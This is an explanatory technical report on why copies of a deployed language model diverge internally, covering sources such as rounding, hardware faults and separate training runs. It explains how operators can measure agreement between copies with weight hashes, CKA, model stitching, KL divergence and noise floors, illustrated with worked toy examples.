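# How Copies of an AI Model Diverge Internally and What This Does to Their Outputs

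## What it means for copies of a model to differ

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes what is likely to come next, one token at a time (a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark). Companies that offer a model to the public run many copies at once because one machine could not answer everybody, and both the companies and their users treat the copies as one model. Yet the copies can compute different numbers internally, for reasons ranging from rounding in the last decimal place to a chip that gives wrong results without warning. These differences may or may not change what a user gets back. Anyone who has to keep copies consistent, or judge whether they are, first has to decide what "the same" means. It can mean at least four things, and copies can be the same in one sense but different in another.

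### One model on many machines

*A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how Anthropic serves its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. The models are too large for a single chip, so Anthropic spreads each one over tens of chips or more. A *node* is a machine, or a group of machines working together, that hosts one copy of a model. That copy is called a *replica*, and the operator intends it to be interchangeable with the copies on other nodes. Anthropic says it aims to give users responses of the same quality whichever hardware platform handles the request.

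A user interacts with an *instance*, which is one running conversation or agent served by a replica. Each instance has its own *context*, meaning the text, tool results and stored notes that go into the model when it answers. One replica can serve many instances at once. A long conversation can also move between replicas, although Anthropic's "sticky" routing tends to send follow-up messages to the server that handled the earlier ones.

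These distinctions mattered in August 2025, when a routing error began sending some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for a much longer context window. The error initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 made it worse, and in the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong servers and got a degraded response. Because routing was sticky, users sent to the wrong servers tended to stay on them while other users noticed nothing, so Anthropic received contradictory complaints. Both sets of servers were called "Sonnet 4" but were not interchangeable, which shows that someone has to check whether copies are equivalent even when they share a name.

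### What is inside a copy

A neural network performs a long series of simple arithmetic operations, arranged in stages called layers. Its *weights* are the numbers that define the model. They are learned in training and normally stay fixed while the model answers. Its *activations* are the intermediate numbers it computes from a particular input, so they change with every input. The pattern of activations that an input produces is the model's *internal representation* of that input.

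*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through a toy example from customer support. The context consists of the three tokens "refund", "order" and "please". The network's layers produce two numbers for the last position, 1.0 and 0.5, and this pair is the representation used to choose the next token. Each of the four candidate tokens stands for an action and has its own pair of output weights. For "look up the order" the weights are 2.0 and 1.0, so its score is 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. The same calculation, with a small constant added for one candidate, gives 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking a clarifying question and −1.0 for denying the request. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities of about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. A real model has far more numbers per position and tens or hundreds of thousands of candidate tokens, but the structure is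 the same.

A second copy could differ from this one in its weights, in the pair (1.0, 0.5), in the four probabilities, or only in the token it outputs. A difference in one of these need not produce a difference in the others, and an even smaller network can show this.

### The smallest example

The function relu(z) leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose a network has one input x and two hidden units, which compute relu(x) and relu(−x). Its output is relu(x) − relu(−x), which always equals x. For x = 3, the units hold 3 and 0, and the output is 3. For x = −2, they hold 0 and 2, and the output is −2.

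Swapping the two units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the number in every weight position. It also changes the hidden activations for x = 3 from (3, 0) to (0, 3). The output is still x, because the units' contributions can be added in any order. The table compares this swap with some other changes to the same network.

| Network | Incoming weights | Outgoing weights | Inside for x = 3 | Inside for x = −2 | Computes |
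|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | (3, 0) | (0, 2) | x |
| Units swapped | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | (0, 3) | (2, 0) | x |
| One unit rescaled | 10, −1 | 0.1, −1 | (30, 0) | (0, 2) | x |
| Idle unit added, computing relu(x − 1) | 1, −1, 1 | 1, −1, 0 | (3, 0, 2) | (0, 2, 0) | x |
| One outgoing sign flipped | 1, −1 | 1, 1 | (3, 0) | (0, 2) | the absolute value of x |

So networks can differ internally and still behave the same. The last row shows that matching hidden units don't guarantee the same behaviour either, because that network has exactly the same two hidden units as the original but computes a different function.

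### Four kinds of sameness

Two copies have *identical weights* if every number in every position matches. They compute *the same function* if they give the same output for every possible input. They have *the same representation up to a change of coordinates* if their internal patterns match after a permitted transformation, such as reordering the units. They have *the same outputs* if they agree on every input tested.

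Identical weights are the strongest of these. They imply the other three if the machines also carry out the arithmetic identically, which real machines often do not. Copies that compute the same function can still have different weights, as the swap shows.

Two copies can agree on every input in a test and still compute different functions. The network in the last row of the table matches the original on every input from zero upward, so a test on a million positive numbers would find no disagreement, even though the two differ on every negative number. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, likewise notes that high agreement between classifiers may only mean that the test inputs were easy, and that classifiers tend to disagree more on unfamiliar inputs.

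Sameness of representation is harder to define, because it depends on which changes of coordinates one allows. Klabunde and colleagues list six classes in common use. The mildest is reordering the units. Rotations and reflections preserve all distances and angles between the patterns for different inputs. Uniform scaling preserves only the angles, and shifting every pattern by the same amount preserves the distances. Invertible linear maps (any stretching, shearing or mixing of coordinates that can be undone) generally preserve neither, and affine maps add a shift to these. The swapped network matches the original after reordering. The rescaled network needs an invertible linear map, since only one of its two units was scaled up tenfold. The network with the idle unit matches under none of the six once there are enough test inputs, because relu(x − 1) cannot be built linearly from relu(x)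 and relu(−x).

The comparison needs enough test inputs. With only the two inputs in the table, a linear map can fit the idle unit. Klabunde and colleagues relay a similar objection from Kornblith and colleagues. If a layer has more units than there are test inputs, a measure that ignores differences due to any invertible linear map will rate all full-rank representations as equivalent, so a perfect score gives an operator no information.

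*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) shows how far representations can differ between networks with one hidden layer that compute the same function. It describes each network by a table of how similar its internal patterns are for every pair of inputs, then correlates the tables of two networks. Networks that compute exactly the same function can have nearly uncorrelated tables, and networks that compute different functions can have highly correlated ones. As in the toy example, the tables can be changed without changing the function by adding units whose effects cancel, duplicating units, and rescaling them. The more spare units a network has, the more its table can vary, up to a limit that does not depend on the function. For relu networks and suitably independent test inputs, the correlation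 with any chosen reference table can then range from almost perfectly positive to almost perfectly negative. With ten test inputs, 44 hidden units beyond the minimum are enough to reach this range. Theiss and colleagues also prove that this variation can disappear if one picks, among all the networks computing a function, one with the smallest possible weights, but this does not establish whether ordinary training finds such a network. The results are theorems about small, shallow networks, so they establish what is possible but not what is typical of a large language model.

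*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that if two language models have exactly the same output probabilities, their last-layer representations match up to an invertible linear map. In the refund example, the four probabilities fix the differences between the four scores, and the scores are linear functions of only two internal numbers, so one can solve for those two numbers. The theorem needs a diversity assumption, which *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) also adopts. Roughly, the tokens' output weights must point in enough different directions to fill the whole representation space. The theorem is consistent with models that have the same outputs but differ by an idle or rescaled unit, because an idle unit breaks the assumption, since no output weight points along it, and rescaling a unit is itself an invertible linear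 map. Both papers apply the theorem only to the last representation before the softmax. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) extends the idea to earlier layers but proves a weaker result, that the representations are nearly the same up to rigid motions.

In practice, the theorem is hard to apply because it requires the models' output probabilities to be exactly equal, and those of separately trained copies will at best be close. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* also constructs two models whose output probabilities are very close, as measured by *KL divergence* (how far one probability distribution lies from another), but whose representations are highly dissimilar.

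If two copies with exact arithmetic give different outputs for the same input, then they differ either in the representation at some layer or in the final step that computes the output from it. Klabunde and colleagues suggest using this to check measures of representational similarity. A measure is suspect if it assigns high similarity to two models that behave in clearly different ways, unless the final layer explains the difference.

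### Where the differences come from

Differences between copies have five sources. They act on different things, and so they call for different remedies.

| Source | What happens | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding during computation | Replicas with the same weights add the same numbers in another order or at another precision | Arithmetic |
| Hardware faults or tampering | A defective chip returns wrong results and raises no error (*silent data corruption*), or somebody alters a copy | Arithmetic; also weights, if the wrong values get stored |
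| Separate training | Copies learn from different data, or in separate training runs | Weights |
| Staggered updates | A new version reaches some nodes before others | Weights, or the serving software and through it the arithmetic |
| Separate contexts | Instances take in different text, tool results or notes | Context |

A *training run* is one complete execution of training, and its *seed* is the number that fixes its planned randomness, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Two runs can share data and settings and still end in different weights. For example, Theiss and colleagues trained networks with two hidden units on XOR (output 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1) from random starting weights and got six distinct solutions. These fell into two families that solve the task with different functions, and the internals of networks from different families were nearly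 uncorrelated.

Anthropic's account covers two more rows of the table. Anthropic's models compute next-token probabilities in a 16-bit number format, but the compiler for the TPUs converted some operations to 32 bits. As a result, operations that should have agreed on the most probable token disagreed, and sometimes that token dropped out of consideration. The fix for the routing error was a staggered update. Anthropic deployed it on September 4 and finished the rollout on its own platform and Google's cloud by September 16, and on Amazon's by September 18.

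Different contexts change a model's internals even when the weights, task and answer are the same. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) reports a test with pairs of prompts that differed only in a delimiter, such as an arrow instead of a colon, and produced the same translation or sum. On the translation prompts, the smallest distance between the two delimiters' representations at the last layer was 2.3 in Mistral-7B and 17.3 in Phi-4-mini. These two figures are not comparable because the models differ in scale. Some distance is expected because the delimiters are different tokens, but in all three models tested the smallest distance was larger at the last layer than at the first, even though the answers agreed.

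### Divergence is not sampling

Two replicas can also give different text because the operator wants variety. Most chat services use *sampling*, which draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. The alternative is *greedy decoding*, also called temperature 0, which always takes the most probable token. In the refund example, even with identical weights, activations and probabilities, two replicas would pick different actions about 53% of the time if each made its own draw.

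Replicas can produce the same text even when they sample, because computers draw from pseudo-random generators, which repeat the same sequence when they start from the same state. Hydari and Iqbal list the conditions for identical text: the same weights, tokenizer, decoding code and context, arithmetic that gives both replicas the same scores, and generators in the same state. Under these conditions, both replicas pick the same first token, so their contexts still match and they pick the same second token, and so on to the end. They supply a script that loads the small model GPT-2 twice on an ordinary processor, starts both generators from one seed, and checks that the sampled texts match.

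A difference between two sampled texts is therefore weak evidence of divergence. A better comparison uses greedy decoding or matched random number generators, or compares the probabilities directly. Greedy decoding removes only the random draw, though, and leaves all five sources in the table in place. Sampling can also trigger one of them. Once two instances have drawn different tokens, their contexts differ, and they compute every later token from different inputs. In an agent, a different token can lead to a different tool call, and so to different tool results.

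### The word "fragmentation"

People sometimes call a set of diverging copies "fragmented", but the term has no settled technical definition. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) calls a concept fragmented if no consistent direction in a model's activations represents it across different groups of images. Its fragmentation score is the share of pairs of groups where the direction carries over no better than chance. *Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?* (2024) measures fragmentation as the number of separate regions into which a classifier divides a sampled plane. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) uses the related phrase "fractured entangled representation" for a network that encodes one principle more than once and tangles together abilities that should be separate, while its outputs look healthy. All three papers describe disorder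 within a single network.

In this report, a group of copies of one model is fragmented when someone relies on the copies to act as one, but their internal computations have come to differ through any of the five sources. Divergence is the process that leads to fragmentation. Neither term implies that the copies' outputs differ.

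## Setting an agreement target and measuring against it

Before measuring whether replicas agree, an operator has to decide what they must agree on. The table lists four possible targets. The strictest is not always the best. An operator who requires identical bits from a customer-service bot will spend resources removing differences that no customer could notice.

| Target | Replicas pass if | Typical use | Main cost |
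|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-identical results | Every computed number matches to the last bit | Audit and replay | Slower arithmetic or more memory, on matching hardware and software |
| Matching output distributions | Token probabilities agree within a tolerance | Model evaluation | Access to the probabilities |
| Matching final answers | Answers mean the same, whatever the wording | Customer answers | A rule or a judge for "the same" |
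| Matching decisions on critical cases | Replicas decide alike on a chosen list of cases | Safety refusals | Building the list and keeping it current |

Somebody who replays a logged conversation to prove what a model produced needs identical bits, because any difference can change one token and send the rest of the replay down a different path. If the model sampled its original reply, the log must also hold the state of the random generator. Most of the overhead comes from using higher precision. Operators usually run these models in 16-bit formats, whose coarse rounding makes results sensitive to the order of additions. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, note that 32-bit weights take twice the memory. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, avoid the extra memory by storing the weights in 16 bits and computing in 32, but they caution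 that higher precision does not theoretically guarantee identical results.

An evaluation score should depend on the model, not on the machine that ran it. Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling many runs and reporting the mean accuracy, average answer length and error bars, or using 32-bit precision if only one greedy run is feasible. Matching distributions is a good target here because it covers every answer the model might have given. Matching accuracy is a much weaker target, because two replicas that are each 97% accurate can disagree on up to 6% of the questions. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, found about 3% disagreement between small image classifiers whose accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other.

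Agreement should be measured by meaning rather than wording, because customers care about the answer. "We've sent your refund" and "Your refund is on its way" should count as a match, but replies offering refunds of $40 and $400 should not. A program can compare amounts or multiple-choice letters, but free text needs a human or another model as judge, and the judge's mistakes add to the measured disagreement.

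An average agreement rate is of little use for refusals, because a replica that wrongly helps with one dangerous request in ten thousand still agrees with the other replicas 99.99% of the time. The operator therefore needs a separate list of critical cases, including requests near the boundary of what the model should refuse, and should count wrong refusals and wrong compliance separately. The list also has to be long, because if two replicas disagree on 1% of such cases, a test of 300 cases will show no disagreement about 5% of the time.

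### Consistency in the EU AI Act

A law can also set the target, though the EU's AI Act leaves it fairly open. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk AI systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and must "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". Providers must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults or inconsistencies inside or around them, and providers may use backup systems to help achieve this. The Commission's *Recital 74* page adds that the appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and the state of the art.

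On a plain reading, the consistency requirement concerns the level of performance. Two replicas that make different mistakes at the same rate could both comply, but a replica that fell below the declared accuracy would be a problem even if the others met it. The article doesn't set an agreement rate between copies or require identical bits. It does require the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, which may provide more exact figures.

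None of this applies yet. Under an amending regulation signed on 8 July 2026 and published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the rules start to apply on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI under the product laws listed in Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. Systems already on the market before the date that applies to them generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

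### Comparing weights

A *hash* is a short string computed from a file, and changing a single bit of the file changes the string. If two weight files have the same hash, they are identical for all practical purposes. Different hashes don't show how much the files differ, and two nodes that store the same weights in different number formats will also have different hashes. A matching file on disk doesn't rule out a fault that corrupted the weights after loading, so it makes sense to hash the weights in memory too.

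Two other measures give the size of a difference. The lists w_A and w_B contain all the weights of copies A and B, and the norm ‖w‖ of a list w is the square root of the sum of the squares of its entries.

- Relative distance = ‖w_A − w_B‖ / ‖w_A‖
- Cosine = (w_A · w_B) / (‖w_A‖ ‖w_B‖), where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up

The small ReLU network from the previous section has incoming and outgoing weights (1, −1, 1, −1). Swapping its two units gives (−1, 1, −1, 1), which computes exactly the same function but lies at a relative distance of 2 and a cosine of −1 from the original, the furthest apart that two vectors of equal norm can be. Flipping one outgoing sign instead gives (1, −1, 1, 1), which changes the function but has a distance of only 1 and a cosine of 0.5. By both measures, the harmless swap is the larger change. The measures are only worth using when each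 position in one copy still corresponds to the same position in the other, as it does for copies that started from the same weights and have trained apart for a short time.

Even then they can miss a small fault that a hash would catch. For example, in a model with a billion weights, setting one weight of typical size to zero produces a relative distance of about 0.00003.

### Comparing representations

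Replicas with the same weights are easy to compare internally because each unit in one corresponds to the same unit in the other. The operator can feed both the same input, subtract the activations and take the relative distance again. Units in copies from separate training runs don't correspond this way, so researchers mostly compare those copies using linear centered kernel alignment (CKA).

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for neural networks. Like the tables that Theiss and colleagues correlated, CKA compares how similar each network's patterns are for every pair of inputs, so nobody has to match up units. Put the first copy's activations in a table X with one row per input and one column per unit, and the second copy's in a table Y with the same inputs in the same order. Subtract from each column its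 own mean. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

YᵀX is the table of dot products between each column of Y and each column of X, and ‖·‖ is again the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so the numerator adds up the squared overlaps between the units of one copy and those of the other. Kornblith and colleagues show that this sum equals the overlap between the two sets of input similarities. The denominator scales the result so that a representation compared with itself scores 1.

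A small example has four inputs and two units, with activations (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The first unit's column is (1, 1, −1, −1) and the second's is (1, −1, 1, −1). Both columns already have mean zero. Each column's dot product with itself is 4, and the dot product of the two columns is 0, so XᵀX has rows (4, 0) and (0, 4), and ‖XᵀX‖ is √32.

Suppose a second copy has the same two units in the opposite order. A raw cosine multiplies matching entries, and the products, input by input, add up to 2 − 2 − 2 + 2 = 0. The cosine is therefore 0, as if the copies had nothing in common. For CKA, YᵀX contains 0, 4, 4, 0. Its squared entries add up to 32, so CKA is 32 / (√32 · √32) = 1.

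A third copy keeps the first unit but replaces the second with the product of the two, whose column is (1, −1, −1, 1). This column has a dot product of 0 with both original columns, so YᵀX contains one 4 and three zeros, and the score is 16 / 32 = 0.5. The four inputs still sit on the corners of a square, but the third and fourth have swapped corners. No information is lost, because multiplying the third copy's two units gives back the original second unit, but a later layer can't recover that unit by adding and scaling alone.

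Rotating or reflecting a representation, reordering its units, or scaling all of it by one factor leaves CKA unchanged. Other linear maps change it. Kornblith and colleagues chose this because training is sensitive to stretching and networks trained from different starting weights develop similar large directions, so a measure that ignored stretching would discard real information. For replicas with the same weights, though, ignoring reordering is a drawback. If two such replicas gave the swapped activations above, CKA would still be 1 even though something was badly wrong.

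*Model stitching* tests whether one copy's later layers can use another copy's representation. An input passes through the early layers of copy A, a small adapter (usually linear), and the later layers of copy B. If the combined network performs as well as B alone, A's early layers supply the information that B's later layers require. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) describes a least-squares fit between the two sets of activations, which gives both an adapter and a similarity score. Alternatively, one can train the adapter until the combined network's outputs are correct.

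In the example, an adapter can undo the swap completely. For the product copy, it can recover only the first unit, so stitching fails if B's later layers use the second unit and succeeds if they don't. CKA is 0.5 either way. But stitching requires fitting an adapter for every pair of copies and every layer, and the result from A to B can differ from the result from B to A. An adapter with enough freedom may also do part of the task itself.

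### Where CKA misleads

The same four inputs are enough to show most of the trouble with CKA.

| Difference between two copies | Linear CKA | Can a later linear layer undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Units swapped | 1 | Yes |
| One unit scaled up tenfold | 0.71 | Yes |
| Second unit replaced by the product of the two | 0.5 | No |
| Spare third unit added, with a huge value for one input | 0.47 | Yes, by ignoring the unit |
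| One copy holds the first unit ten times, the other holds the second ten times | 0.20 | Yes |
| A weak third unit deleted (the product of the two, at a tenth of the size) | Above 0.9999 | No |

The only change here that scores worse than 0.47 is harmless, while a change that scores almost 1 removes something a later layer might rely on.

With k duplicates instead of ten, the toy score is 2k/(k² + 1), which approaches zero as k grows. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that linear CKA can tend to zero for pairs of networks that compute the same function, and that duplicating units is enough to cause this. It also shows that removing such redundant freedom from the representations before comparing them fixes the problem.

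The sensitivity to a single input has a formula. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, take a representation and a copy of it, and move some of the copy's points further and further away in one direction. If only one of n points moves, CKA falls towards

1/(n − 1) × (the point's original squared length / the average squared length) × √d

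where d is the effective number of dimensions that the data fill. In the toy case this is 1/3 × 1 × √2 = 0.47. With 10,000 inputs, an effective dimension of 25 and a point of typical length, it is about 0.0005. That is the extreme case, but one wild activation can clearly pull down the score of two copies that match on everything else. The next layer can ignore the shift if its weights have no component in that direction. Davari and colleagues also give an optimisation procedure that pushes CKA up or down with little change in what the network does, so a CKA score is poor evidence against anybody with a reason to fake it.

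The weak-unit row has a counterpart in real networks. Ding and colleagues, cited by Davari and colleagues, found that removing a representation's low-variance directions made it significantly less useful for predicting labels, while CKA hardly changed. This is the most worrying of the failures for someone checking safety refusals, because a rare decision could depend on a direction that is barely active on most inputs.

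Too few inputs cause the opposite error. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) finds that unrelated random representations get high CKA scores when they have many dimensions and the test has few inputs, because each input's similarity to itself dominates the comparison. For independent, normally distributed random numbers, the expected score is roughly p/(n + p), where p is the number of units and n is the number of inputs. With 4,000 units, that is 0.80 for 1,000 inputs and 0.04 for 100,000. *Debiased CKA*, which corrects for the self-similarity terms, removes most of the effect. An operator with a wide model and a small test set should use it by default.

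Papers also use the name CKA for different calculations. *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) shows that these variants give different results on the same data, depending on how they measure the similarity of two inputs, which estimator they use and how they express the score. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) notes that the choice of estimator can have a large effect. A threshold borrowed from another team is therefore useful only if both teams calculate CKA the same way.

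CKA doesn't obey the triangle inequality, the rule that two points close to a third can't be far from each other, as Davari and colleagues note, citing Williams and colleagues. This matters to anyone comparing many copies with one reference. Taking the arccosine of the score gives an angle, which does obey the rule. A CKA of 0.99 is an angle of about 8 degrees, so two copies that each score 0.99 against the reference may be up to about 16 degrees apart, which is a CKA of 0.96. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) uses the arccosine to spread out high scores that would otherwise crowd together near 1.

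### What a second measure adds

*Neighbour overlap* is the share of an input's nearest neighbours in one copy that are also its nearest neighbours in the other. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) explains how it differs from CKA. If one copy stretches long distances more than short ones, CKA falls even though every input keeps its neighbours. By contrast, random scatter equal to 10% of the distances' overall spread lowers CKA by only about 0.005 but may change which inputs are closest. High CKA with low overlap therefore suggests that the copies share a coarse layout but differ in fine detail. *RL's Razor* (2025) gives the formula for a hybrid, CKNNA, which applies CKA's sums only to pairs of inputs that are near neighbours of each other in both copies.

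Stitching adds a link to behaviour. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that CKA values have no intuitive meaning, and finds that a version of CKA computed on specially constructed inputs can differ considerably from what stitching on such inputs implies. No internal measure seems good enough to make these combinations unnecessary. A benchmark that Klabunde and colleagues describe compared over 20 representational measures with accuracy, disagreement and differences in output probabilities, and none of the measures was consistently best.

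Nearly all of this research concerns networks from separate training runs. For replicas that differ only because of rounding or a hardware fault, subtracting one replica's activations from the other's is simpler and more sensitive.

### Comparing outputs

*Output disagreement* is the fraction of inputs on which two copies give different answers. It is easy to understand and can be measured without access to the model's internals. However, it counts slightly different answers the same as completely different ones, and it does not identify inputs where a copy's top two answers scored almost equally.

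*KL divergence per token* uses the probabilities. At each position, let p be the reference replica's probability for a candidate token and q the other replica's. Then

KL = Σ p · ln(p/q)

with the sum over all candidate tokens, and the result in nats. One averages this over positions. Both replicas must be continuing the same text, so the usual method is to fix one answer in advance and have each replica compute its probabilities at every position without generating anything.

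In the earlier refund example the probabilities were about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. If a second replica has 60%, 24%, 14% and 2%, the KL divergence is 0.64 · ln(0.64/0.60) + 0.20 · ln(0.20/0.24), or about 0.0048 nats, and under greedy decoding both replicas still look up the order. If instead two tokens have probabilities of 50.1% and 49.9% in one replica and the reverse in the other, the divergence is about 0.000008 nats, six hundred times smaller, but greedy decoding picks different tokens. Such near-ties occur in real models. In one run reported by Yuan and colleagues, the words "have" and "know" had probabilities of 46.65% and 46.64%.

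Per-token divergences add up over a reply. An average of 0.0048 nats over 1,000 tokens makes 4.8 nats, so a text sampled from the reference replica is typically over a hundred times more probable under that replica than under the other. KL also depends on which replica is the reference, and it becomes infinite if the other replica gives zero probability to a token that has a nonzero probability under the reference. That can happen when the decoding code discards unlikely tokens, or when a bug discards a likely one, as on Anthropic's TPUs. It helps to compare the probabilities before any tokens are discarded, or to use Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each replica with the average of the two and can't exceed ln 2, about 0.69 nats.

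The *position of the first differing token* can be found from the generated texts alone. Yuan and colleagues call it the divergence index and read a higher value as greater consistency. It depends on how many runs are compared, because the earliest difference among them determines it. Replies that never diverge have no index and must be counted separately. The share of replies that match in full also depends on their length. If each token has a 0.1% chance of flipping, about 90% of 100-token replies will match in full, but only 37% of 1,000-token replies. Yuan and colleagues stop comparing probabilities at the first difference, as do Fu and colleagues, because the contexts no longer match after it.

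### The noise floor

The *noise floor* is how much a replica disagrees with itself when run repeatedly on the same input, for instance because it samples its outputs. Only disagreement above this floor is evidence that two replicas have diverged.

The right baseline for disagreement between two replicas is the average of their disagreements with themselves. If each of the two refund replicas draws its actions at random, the first disagrees with itself 53.0% of the time and the second 56.2%, for an average of 54.6%. They disagree with each other 54.8% of the time, which is above the average but below the second replica's disagreement with itself, so using the second replica alone as the baseline would hide the difference between them. The excess over the average always equals half the sum of the squared differences in probability, here 0.16 percentage points. It would take roughly 100,000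 pairs of draws just to bring the standard error of the measured disagreement down to that size. Comparing the probabilities directly shows the difference without any sampling, which is a strong reason to do so wherever the operator can get them.

Greedy decoding lowers the floor but doesn't remove it, because rounding can vary with whatever else the machine is processing. Fu and colleagues measured this effect by running one question repeatedly alongside other randomly chosen questions and recording the standard deviation and range of each candidate token's probability across runs. The variation was much larger for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 than for those near 0 or 1, so a floor measured on easy questions will be too low for hard ones. Measuring on a lightly loaded machine can also give too low a floor. Yuan and colleagues tested 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two GPU counts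 and three batch sizes (how many requests the machine processes together). An operator should similarly test the range of conditions that replicas meet in service.

Sometimes the comparison is a correlation. Suppose a grader scores each replica's answers to the same 500 questions, and the two sets of scores correlate at r = 0.72. Some of the shortfall from 1 is noise. The psychologist Charles Spearman published a correction for this in 1904:

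corrected r = r / √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

The reliability of a replica is the correlation between its scores on two separate runs. If both replicas have a reliability of 0.8 and the observed correlation between them is 0.72, the correlation corrected for unreliability is 0.72 / 0.8 = 0.90, so some real difference remains. An observed correlation of 0.80 would be corrected to 1.

The correction assumes that the noise in the two replicas is independent. When reliabilities are low, the corrected correlation is unstable and can exceed 1. The correction is meant for correlations, so it shouldn't be applied to a disagreement rate or a KL divergence. A correlation is also unaffected by a constant gap, so r would not change if one replica's answers all scored a point lower. Customers get single, noisy answers, so they experience the uncorrected disagreement.

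### A measuring procedure

1. Write down the target, the tolerance and the test inputs before collecting any results. Keep critical cases in a separate set.
2. Hash the weights, the tokenizer and the serving configuration on every node. If the weights should match and the hashes differ, find out why before going further.
3. Send every replica the same sequence of tokens. Check the tokens themselves, since two nodes can wrap the same message in different system text.
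4. Run each replica against itself on these inputs, under normal load, to get the noise floor.
5. Have all replicas score one fixed set of answers, and compute the KL divergence per token. Look at the worst positions as well as the average, because a fault that affects one token in a thousand barely moves the average.
6. Let the replicas generate answers greedily. Record the share of identical texts, the position of the first differing token in the rest, and the disagreement in final answers.
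7. Run the critical cases, count wrong refusals and wrong compliance separately, and state how large a true disagreement rate the number of cases could have missed.
8. If the difference exceeds both the noise floor and the tolerance, look inside. For replicas with the same weights, subtract the activations layer by layer and find the first layer where the gap exceeds its own noise floor. For copies with different weights, use debiased CKA together with stitching or neighbour overlap, and include an unrelated model to see what a low score looks like on these inputs.

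## Whether internal differences reach the outputs

An operator who finds a gap between the activations of two copies doesn't yet know whether to act on it. In the small ReLU network, a change could be harmless or harmful. To learn which case is closer to real networks, researchers train the same network several times and compare the results, so nearly all of the evidence concerns copies whose weights differ because of separate training. Replicas that load the same weight file and differ only by rounding start out far closer together, so the sizes of these effects don't apply to them.

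The worry predates today's language models, and D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) called it *underspecification*. Many models can score about equally well on the same training data and accuracy target, and the seed can decide which one a training run returns. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) cites that work for two findings. Models that differ only in their seed can reach nearly equal accuracy yet disagree on individual predictions, and their measured biases can shift with the seed of pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text).

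### How little it takes to separate two runs

Training runs with the same seed can still produce different models. *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020) reports that an image classifier trained repeatedly from the same starting weights, with the data in the same order, ended up different each time because the GPU's arithmetic varied between runs.

Chang and colleagues did the same with a publicly released language model of one billion weights. They repeated its pretraining twice from the original seed and identical starting weights, for 69,369 steps and about 100 billion tokens each time. They also compared three short runs step by step to see how soon such runs diverge. After the first step, at least 93 of the model's 99 weight tables differed, with a relative distance of 0.0000025. By step 100 the distance had grown more than seven thousandfold, to 0.019 for two runs on one machine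 and 0.020 for runs on different machines. Chang and colleagues suspect the cause is a part of the attention calculation that adds numbers in a varying order, but they did not isolate it.

At the end of training, the cosine similarity between the first rerun's weights and the original's was only 0.110. For two runs with different seeds, it was 0.0004, so sharing a seed made the final weights slightly more similar. The relative distance was 1.34 for the rerun and 1.42 for different seeds, compared with about 1.41 for unrelated weight vectors of equal norm.

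Rounding on a GPU happens at every step, so these reruns can't show whether a single small disturbance would have been enough. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Butterfly Effect* with ResNet-20, a small image network. They trained it to a chosen point, copied it, slightly changed the weights of one copy, and trained both copies to the end on the same data in the same order with deterministic arithmetic. Any further divergence had to come from the change they made. At the start of training, changing a single weight was enough to make the copies reach different solutions. The same changes had much less effect after 0.5% of training, and halfway through, only a change of about 10% of the starting weights' scale had an effect.

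To judge whether two copies had reached different solutions, the researchers moved in a straight line from one copy's weights to the other's and measured how far the training loss rose above a linear interpolation between the two copies' losses. They call this rise a *barrier*. A high barrier means the copies have settled in separate regions of good weights, and averaging their weights would give a worse network.

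Reordering one copy's units creates a barrier without changing the function, so a barrier may not matter to someone who only uses the outputs. Kwok and colleagues therefore matched the units of the two copies and measured again. This didn't lower the barriers, although earlier work found that the same kind of matching lowers them somewhat between networks with unrelated starting weights. They can't rule out that a better matching method would lower the barriers, but they think it more likely that the copies had learned different functions. A wider and shallower network with a slower start to training was more stable, but it was still sensitive at the beginning of training.

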